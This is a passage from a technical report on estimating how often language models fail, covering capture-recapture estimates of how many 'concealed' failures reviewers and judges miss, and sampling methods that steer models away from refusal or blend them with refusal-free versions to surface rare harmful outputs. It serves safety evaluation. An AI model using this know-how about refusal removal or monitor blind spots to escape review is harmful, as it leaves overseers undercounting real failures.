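Capture-recapture avoids the need for artificial failures. Ecologists catch some animals, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably included about half the population. For two detectors that find n₁ and n₂ failures, with m found by both, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is

n₁n₂/m.

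A version by Chapman reduces the bias in small samples, and Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, give it as

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

The difference matters when reviewers find few failures. If two reviewers find eight and six failures, with one in common, Lincoln-Petersen gives an estimate of 48 failures in total and Chapman gives 30.5. If they have none in common, Lincoln-Petersen divides by zero and Chapman gives 62. Neither estimate is very reliable when one shared failure changes it this much.

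Suppose two reviewers in the running example each read the whole log and find 550 failures. They have 425 of these in common, 405 open and 20 concealed. Both formulas then give about 712 failures. The usual variance formula gives a standard error of about 8, so the 95 percent interval runs from 696 to 727, well below the true 1,000.

The reviewers worked separately, and their chances of recognising any given failure were independent. But their findings are correlated across the log, because both tend to find open failures and miss concealed ones. Each reviewer finds 77 percent of the failures the other found, so their sensitivity appears to be 77 percent when it is actually 55 percent. A developer who measures a judge's sensitivity on failures that experts have found can overestimate it in the same way. If the judge and the experts have the sensitivities in this example, dividing the judge's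 550 findings by 0.77 again gives an estimate of 712 failures.

This kind of positive dependence makes the estimate too low, and negative dependence makes it too high, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes. Negative dependence could arise if two reviewers specialised in different kinds of failure.

Communication between reviewers can also bias the estimate. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows that estimates of the number of drug users can be seriously biased when one service refers people directly to another, because the overlap no longer comes from two separate searches. If the first reviewer passed every finding to the second, who confirmed them all, the estimate would fall to 675, which is only the number of failures that at least one of them had found.

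*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) uses a weaker assumption, that two detectors are independent among cases with the same recorded features. If the developer classifies each finding as open or concealed and applies Lincoln-Petersen to each kind separately, the estimate is 500 + 500 = 1,000. But the recorded features must account for all the differences in difficulty that affect both reviewers. Suppose both reviewers have a 0.4 chance of recognising each failure in one half of the concealed failures, and neither can recognise any in the other half. Each reviewer still finds 100 concealed failures, but the overlap is now 40, so the estimate is 250 concealed failures and 750 in total.

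### Adding more detectors

A third detector makes it possible to test whether all the detectors are independent, but not to measure how many failures all three miss. With three reviewers like those in the example, a model that assumes independence estimates 759 failures and fits the counts badly. The usual next step is a log-linear model, which allows each pair of detectors to be dependent but assumes no further dependence among all three. If n₁₁₀ is the number of failures found by the first two detectors but not the third, and so on, this model estimates the number that all three miss as

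n₁₁₁n₁₀₀n₀₁₀n₀₀₁ / (n₁₁₀n₁₀₁n₀₁₁).

It fits the counts perfectly and estimates about 1,400 failures, 40 percent too many.

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that models that fit the data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals, because the data contain no count of the cases that every detector missed. For instance, the log could contain another 5,000 failures that no detector can recognise, and none of the counts would change. They advise against publishing an estimate unless there is a good reason to believe the assumption that links the missed cases to the observed ones.

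### The record in epidemiology and software

The choice of statistical model can greatly change an estimate of how many cases are hidden. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* (Jones, Welton and colleagues, 2015) estimated how many people inject drugs in Bristol, using lists from drug treatment, a needle exchange and a criminal justice team. The lists included 2,450 different people. Five of the 11 models fitted equally well, yet the estimates ranged from 2,740 to 6,890.

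The main difficulty was that people already in long-term treatment and people who had just started had different chances of appearing on the other lists. The researchers restricted the treatment list to new cases, removed direct referrals and accounted for unstable housing. They also used outside evidence, combining the number of drug-related deaths in the city with the death rate in a large group of people who inject drugs. Their final estimate was 2,770. A developer would also benefit from evidence that doesn't depend on anyone recognising a failure in a transcript, such as a record of how often code that a model called "tested" later broke.

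Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016), in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, tested five methods on simulated outbreaks of 5,000 cases. Three surveillance systems detected the cases, and in some scenarios detection depended on a patient's age, location or referral from another system. No method was unbiased in all eight scenarios. In the most complex one, methods that let detection depend on earlier detections came within 20 to 30 percent of the true number. Braeye and colleagues note that earlier reviewers had called capture-recapture an "act of faith", but they still encourage its use where the dependence is fairly simple and well understood.

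Software inspection resembles the review of model outputs more closely, because several people check the same document for defects. Briand and colleagues used eight versions of requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects and each read by six to eight professionals at a NASA centre. They formed every possible team of a given size and compared six estimators of the total number of defects with the known totals. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator was satisfactory, and even the one they preferred for teams of three was typically 27 percent too low. The known totals included only defects that people had already discovered, so the estimates may have fallen further short of the true totals.

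El Emam and Laitenberger were more optimistic about teams of two. In their simulations, an estimator that allows for inspectors of different ability led to better decisions than never reinspecting a document. It worked well when its assumptions held, but there is no way to ensure that they hold in a real inspection. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) found that most software engineering work on the method evaluated estimators, and called for more experience of using it in practice.

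### Deeper investigation of a random subsample

Instead of assuming that two detectors are independent, the developer can make them independent by design. Investigators examine a random subsample much more thoroughly, for example by rerunning code, checking sources and reading the full record of tool use. Because the subsample is random, a failure's chance of selection doesn't depend on whether routine reviewers recognised it. Doerfler and colleagues call this the anchor stream design. If investigators examine a share ψ of the log, the estimate is

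known failures + (newly found failures)/ψ.

Suppose they examine a 10 percent subsample of the log and recognise every failure in that subsample. They find about 45 of the 450 failures that routine reviewers missed, so the estimate is 550 + 45/0.1 = 1,000. Its standard error is about 64, compared with 83 for the Chapman estimator and 95 for an estimate from the subsample alone.

Deep investigation is slow, and ten percent of the log is 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 2,000 would contain only 0.9 missed failures on average. In about 41 percent of such samples, investigators would find none and the estimate would stay at 550. The two-phase methods from earlier sections can help if reviewers mark conversations they are unsure about. If 20,000 doubtful conversations contained 300 of the missed failures, the best split of 2,000 investigations between the doubtful conversations and the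 rest would reduce the standard error from about 474 to about 325.

*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the design to routine detectors that raise false alarms. Suppose routine reviewers report 600 failures, 50 of them false. A 10 percent subsample would include about 60 of these reports, and investigators would confirm 55. If they also find 45 failures in the subsample that the routine reviewers missed, the estimated total is 600 × 55/60 + 45/0.1 = 1,000.

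Both teams applied the design to breast cancer recurrences in Georgia, where trained staff examined the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients. They assumed this examination was accurate. Ge and colleagues define a true recurrence as one that a full review under the programme's rules would identify, which makes the review correct by definition. A developer could define failures the same way, but the estimate would then exclude anything the full investigation can't detect. If the investigators recognised only 60 percent of the failures that routine reviewers missed, the estimate would average 820, which is still closer to the truth than 550.

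### Reporting a range

When no single assumption is convincing, the developer can report the prevalence under several. Suppose planted failures give a reliable sensitivity of 0.9 for open failures, but nobody knows the figure for concealed ones. The 450 open findings imply 500 open failures, and the total depends on the assumed chance of recognising a concealed one:

| Assumed chance of recognising a concealed failure | Concealed failures | All failures | Prevalence |
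|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 700 | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.15% |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 0.25% |

With two detectors, the developer can instead vary the strength of their dependence. If n₁₀ and n₀₁ are the numbers of failures that only one detector found, the number that both missed is

ω × n₁₀n₀₁/m,

where ω is the odds ratio between the two detectors' findings. Lincoln-Petersen assumes that ω is 1. In the example, n₁₀ and n₀₁ are both 125, so a range of 1 to 10 for ω gives 712 to 1,043 failures. The true value of ω is 8.8, which is far higher than a developer would be likely to guess for two reviewers who never spoke to each other. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) develops intervals that allow for both a range of dependence and sampling error, and applies them to three overlapping samples of people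 who inject drugs in Brussels.

The lower end of such a range is more secure than the upper end. If every report is correct, the log contains at least the 675 failures that one or both reviewers found. The upper end depends on the lowest sensitivity the developer is willing to consider, so the developer should choose the range of sensitivities before seeing the results and explain the choice.

Comparisons between model versions need the same treatment, because reviewers' sensitivity, like a judge's, can drop from one version to the next. Suppose a new version also produces 1,000 failures, of which 800 are concealed. Reviewers would find 180 open failures and 160 concealed ones, and the measured rate would fall by 38 percent even though the model had not improved. Before claiming that the new version fails less often, the developer would need evidence that the reviewers' sensitivity hadn't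 fallen by that much.

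## Sampling from altered models to estimate very small failure probabilities

A log contains only the outputs that a model has already produced, but a developer who can run the model can generate new ones and control how it generates them. If the model fails once in a million answers to some prompt, the developer can alter it until it fails in half of them, collect plenty of failures, and then correct for the alteration with weights much like the inverse-probability weights on logged conversations.

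### Reweighting outputs from another model

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes output x in reply to a given prompt, and let q(x) be the same probability for the altered model. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The original model's chance of failure on this prompt is

P = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The last expression is an average over the altered model's outputs, so the developer can generate k of them and calculate

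P̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ)p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

This method is called importance sampling. Its estimate is right on average if the altered model can write every failure that the original can.

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers, the altered one fails in half of them, and both produce the same kinds of failures in the same proportions. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The developer finds about 250 failures in 500 outputs from the altered model, which gives an estimate of 0.0001 with a relative standard error of 4.5 percent. Sampling directly from the original model would require five million outputs to be as precise.

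Real gains are much smaller, because the two models' failures differ and the weights vary. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the weight of an output is a product with one ratio for each token:

p(x)/q(x) = Π p(xₜ | earlier tokens)/q(xₜ | earlier tokens).

Suppose the ratios are independent, average 1 and have a standard deviation of only 0.1. The variance of the weight is then 1.01ᵀ − 1 for an output of T tokens:

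| Tokens | Variance of the weight | Effective sample size of 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 820 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 370 |
| 500 | 144 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | Less than 1 |

At 500 tokens, a typical weight is about 0.08, and a few outputs with enormous weights bring the average up to 1. Most samples contain none of those outputs, so the estimate is usually too low.

### Steering a model towards failure

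In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model by steering, which means changing its internal activations as it writes. They compare the average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then partly remove that direction from the activations so the model refuses less often.

Two techniques limit how much the weights vary. In the first, the steered model writes only the opening of each answer and the original model writes the rest, so every later ratio is 1. The second blends the two models' probabilities at each token. If the original model supplies half of the blend, no single ratio can exceed 2. This protects less than the defensive mixture described earlier because the limits multiply across tokens, so 20 tokens could still produce a weight of about a million. An automated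 search on a tenth of the prompts sets the steering strength, the point where the original model takes over, and the blend.

The main test used 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, a judge rated the answer harmful for 1.6 percent of requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

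Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched these brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison leaves out requests for which brute force found no failures, so it mostly tests probabilities of one in 10,000 or more. For probabilities near one in 10,000, the brute-force estimate depends on about one failure. The method also produced much smaller estimates, including 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, which are too small to check with 10,000 direct samples.

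### One prompt or many

These estimates measure the chance of failure on one prompt. A product's failure rate is the average of those chances over all the prompts users send, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose that out of a million prompts, 990,000 each have a one in ten million chance of producing a failure and 10,000 each have a 1 percent chance. The model will fail about 100 times, a rate of 0.01 percent, which is 1,000 times the risk of a typical prompt. A developer who measured the risk of 100 random prompts perfectly would have a 37 percent chance of including none of the risky ones, and in that case would report a rate 1,000 times too low.

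Small changes in wording can have effects of this size. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million with the original wording to 28 percent with the worst paraphrase. Direct sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers more often.

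Estimating a product's failure rate therefore still requires a good sample of prompts, such as the logged conversations that OpenAI replays in its deployment simulation. Importance sampling can reduce the number of outputs needed for each prompt, but not the error from having too few prompts.

### Extrapolating between two versions of a model

Logit-path extrapolation is another approach, and it does not use weights. The developer blends a model with a less safe version of it by combining the logarithms of their token probabilities, then measures the failure rate of several blends that fail often. The developer plots the logarithm of the failure rate against the original model's share of the blend, and extends the line to a share of 100% to estimate the original model's failure rate.

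In a test on Qwen 3 4B and a version of it without refusals, the method needed up to 30 times fewer outputs than direct sampling. That figure applies only to the task of distinguishing prompts that would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts from those that wouldn't. None of the prompts had produced a harmful answer in 100 attempts. A method can rank prompts well on this task even if its estimated probabilities are wrong by a large factor.

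One objection is that the line may miss the original model's most common type of failure. Suppose the original model reveals a secret password outright once in a million answers and gives it away through a hint once in 100,000. If the less safe version often reveals the password outright but rarely hints, the line will give an estimate of about one in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

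Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed a version that needs labels at only one point on the line. It uses a model from before and after training that was meant to suppress a failure. If M is the earlier model and N the later one, the amplified model's probability for each token is proportional to

p(M) × [p(M)/p(N)]^α.

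Setting α to −1 gives the later model, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values move past the earlier model in the direction opposite to training, which should make the failure more common.

To choose α, ALE generates unlabelled outputs at a range of α values and measures how much each amplified model differs from M. It uses these measurements to estimate the range over which the logarithm of the failure rate still rises linearly with α. The developer then labels about 1,000 outputs from the upper end of that linear range.

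Those outputs also give the slope of the line. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities p_α(y) of all failing outputs y. Differentiating its logarithm gives

d ln P/dα = Σ [p_α(y)/P(α)] × d ln p_α(y)/dα.

The right-hand side is the average rate, over failures, at which log-probability changes with α. The developer can calculate it from the token probabilities of the sampled failures.

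In the paper's main example, the model should compare two secret codes without leaking information through its running time. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12 percent) failed. If the slope were 1.8, the estimate for the earlier model would be 0.12 × e^(−1.8 × 4.5), or about 37 in a million. For the later model it would be about 6 in a million. Small errors in the slope have a larger effect the farther the estimate is extrapolated. An error of 0.2 would change the later model's estimate by a factor of three.

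Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, all for versions of one model writing short pieces of code. Thirty-seven estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The researchers also reweighted the same outputs by importance sampling. For five of the harder cases, the next table gives each estimate as a multiple of the directly measured rate. Coverage is the share of directly sampled failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified model's failures.

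| Coding task and training step | Direct failure rate | Coverage | ALE's extrapolation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 329, step 10 | 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| Task 502, step 8 | 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| Task 502, step 9 | 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Task 329, step 7 | 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Task 400, step 10 | 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Reweighting was more accurate when the amplified model failed in the same ways as the original, but could be badly wrong when it failed in other ways. In the first row, its estimate was 77 times too low. The upper end of its 95 percent interval was only 2 percent of the measured rate, because resampling can't produce kinds of failure missing from the sample. In the second row, one rare failure with a very large weight probably made the estimate 11 times too high.

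Extrapolation did better in these cases because it requires only that the total failure rate keep following the line, not that the same failures appear at both ends. That isn't guaranteed, and in the third row its estimate was eight times too low. The developer also can't calculate coverage without the large direct sample that the method is meant to replace. A wide gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

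### Copying promising outputs

Weighted ensemble sampling uses only the original model, so it avoids relying on an altered model that fails in different ways. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method from simulations of molecules. The model starts many outputs at once and pauses at intervals. At each pause, software sorts the unfinished outputs into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies outputs in small groups and drops some from large ones.

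For example, suppose ten of 1,000 unfinished stories seem like they may turn toxic, and each story starts with a weight of 0.001. The software resamples the ten to get 500 stories, and does the same with the other 990. Each group keeps its total weight, so stories in the first group now have a weight of 0.00002 each and those in the second 0.00198. The original model writes every continuation. The final estimate is the total weight of the stories that fail. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average however the software forms the groups.

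The grouping does affect precision. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic continuation about 1.24 times in 100,000. The method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, at the best settings, when it grouped samples by the model's internal activations early on and by a toxicity score later. With the toxicity score alone, it was 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, because the opening of a story gives little sign of how it will end.

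Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the best version's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the rate itself. Direct sampling would have had a standard deviation of 2.9 in 100,000. The steered method of Angell and colleagues, as run by Liu and colleagues, had 3.7 in 100,000, worse than direct sampling. This is far from a gain of 10 to 20 times, although the model and task were different and a few extreme weights can dominate such a comparison. Liu and colleagues also rank the methods by how close their average estimates came to a reference rate, but that rate is based on only about 13 toxic stories, so differences of a few percent mean little.

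Weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. From the same samples, weighted ensemble gave estimates of 28.5 to 33.0, while the steered method gave 12.1. The steered method's settings favoured failures under the original definition, so its samples contained too few of the milder ones.

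### Searching for inputs that fail

The developer can also change the inputs instead of the model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. The failures were highly concentrated. In one problem about coloured golf balls, 82 percent of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

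Their cross-entropy method starts by drawing names and numbers uniformly. After each round, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures. After ten rounds, it mixes some uniform sampling back in (a defensive mixture). Each problem's weight is its probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under the new distribution.

The gain over uniform sampling ranged from none to a factor of 156. The largest gain was for the majority vote of 16 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a problem where 81 percent of failures involved the number 35. Majority voting removes random slips and leaves the systematic errors. With a vote of four answers, the gain on the same problem was only a factor of 1.06. Kim and colleagues also report each gain at the number of search samples that worked best for that case, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

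The resulting failure rate applies to uniformly chosen versions of a maths problem, not to the problems users send. A similar limit applies to the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), which draws prompts from an artificial distribution and looks for extremely long or repetitive answers. The method raises the threshold for length or repetition in steps and multiplies the probabilities of passing each one. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of four steps, the final probability is one in 10,000. The method needs only the model's answers, and as few as 200 can be enough. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as controlled reference measures and warn against reading them as estimates of how often such answers occur in deployment.

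### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how dangerous the worst prompt will be when a model receives far more prompts than its developer tested. They measure the chance of failure, p, on each test prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each score is, fit a straight line, and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

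Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the tenth worst has a one in a million chance of producing a failure and the worst has a one in 10,000 chance. If p is that chance, a straight line on this scale means −ln p shrinks by the same factor, here two thirds, each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast chance of failure is therefore about 0.2 percent for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7 percent for the worst of 100,000.

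The main tests used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72 percent were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 log scale, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but isn't the probability of a harmful answer in general. Importance sampling could estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt.

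The forecasts were too low only 34 percent of the time. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why they are usually too high. Fitting a line to only ten extreme scores raises the forecast on average. Relative to the spread of the scores, the size of this effect depends on the number of scores and how far the line extends, not on the model. The paper also notes that the line is used to estimate a level that the worst prompt in a large deployment will exceed about 63 percent of the time. A perfect forecast of that level would therefore be too low about 63 percent of the time, so 34 percent indicates substantial overprediction.

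The forecast can still be too low if the test set lacks a rare, dangerous kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of containing none of these, while a deployment with 100,000 prompts would contain about ten. If the test set has none, its ten worst prompts provide no information about the trick. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make their failures easier to forecast, which reduced forecast errors in a password game and a simple navigation task.

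### Estimating probabilities from a model's internals

All these methods depend on finding some failures or measuring their probability on particular prompts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of failures that no search can find. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

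ARC tested the idea on language models with one to four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, and an input counted as a "failure" if the model's top prediction for the next token was one particular token. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could use about as much compute as 65,000 runs of the model.

Two methods used importance sampling over inputs. A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, recorded the model's final activations on n random inputs and split each into two uncorrelated parts. It then paired every first part with every second part to make n² artificial activations, and counted how many would produce the target token. Importance sampling was more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition, and both did better than direct sampling.

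That ranking depended partly on the scoring. Many estimates were exactly zero, which would have given an infinite penalty. ARC therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer who needs the estimates wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the adjustment with a score that stays finite at zero. They found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while the decomposition tended to overestimate them. The two parts of an activation can be uncorrelated without being independent, so combining them as if they were independent can distort the probabilities.

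Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that moves through activation space in steps towards the target token and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method was the most accurate for two of the three model sizes and about as accurate as the decomposition for the third. When the score penalised an estimate ten times too low almost five times as much as one ten times too high, the decomposition scored better because it tends to overestimate. Their method's assumption that activations follow a particular statistical distribution is also a source of bias.

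The failures in these experiments are still very different from those in the rest of this report. A developer worried about one token could block it, but advice can be harmful in countless forms, and whether it is harmful depends on the whole answer.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access needed | Right on average? | Main way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting a steered model | Model weights | Yes, if the steered model can write every failure | Misses failures that the steered model rarely writes |
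| Logit-path extrapolation and ALE | Token probabilities from two versions | No | The failure rate leaves the straight line |
| Weighted ensemble | Ability to pause and copy outputs; activations for the best results | Yes | Poor grouping makes it less precise than direct sampling |
| Cross-entropy search over inputs | Answers only, and a known distribution of inputs | Yes, with some uniform sampling | Gains little when failures are scattered |
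| Forecasting from the worst prompts | Failure probability for each prompt | No | Test prompts miss a rare, dangerous kind |
| Activation methods | Internal activations | No | The assumed distribution is wrong |

A method that is right on average can still give an estimate far below the truth for almost every sample of practical size. Before relying on any of these methods for a rate of one in a million, a developer can test it on a more common failure of the same kind, where direct sampling gives a reliable answer. The developer can also compare estimates from two models altered in different ways, since they are less likely to miss the same failures.

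Outside auditors have fewer options. Without the model's weights or token probabilities, they can search over inputs, or use a weighted ensemble if the provider lets them continue partial outputs.

### Why the labels still matter

Each method estimates how often a judge would label the original model's outputs as failures. When real failures are rare, the judge's false positives can far outnumber them, as they can in a random sample.

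With importance sampling, a single labeling mistake can also greatly distort the estimate. Suppose the original model fails on one answer in a million, the altered model fails on half, and the developer labels 1,000 of the altered model's outputs. Each real failure has a weight of 0.000002, but each ordinary output has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one ordinary output, the estimate rises by 0.002, which is 2,000 times the true rate. A judge that wrongly flags one ordinary output in 10,000 would make such a mistake in about 5 percent of samples this size. As with failures reported in unflagged conversations, experts should check the flagged outputs with the largest weights.

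False alarms also affect the brute-force figures that researchers use for comparison. If a judge wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 and each request is tried 10,000 times, about 63 percent of requests will have at least one answer labelled "harmful", even if the model never fails. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judges are fallible, and false alarms could account for some of the 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Label errors matter less for ALE's code tests and Kim and colleagues' maths problems, because software can check those answers against fixed rules.

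Failures that a judge misses are harder to detect. An altered model produces many failures that can be used to measure the judge's sensitivity, but these failures, like planted ones, may be easier to recognise than the original model's.
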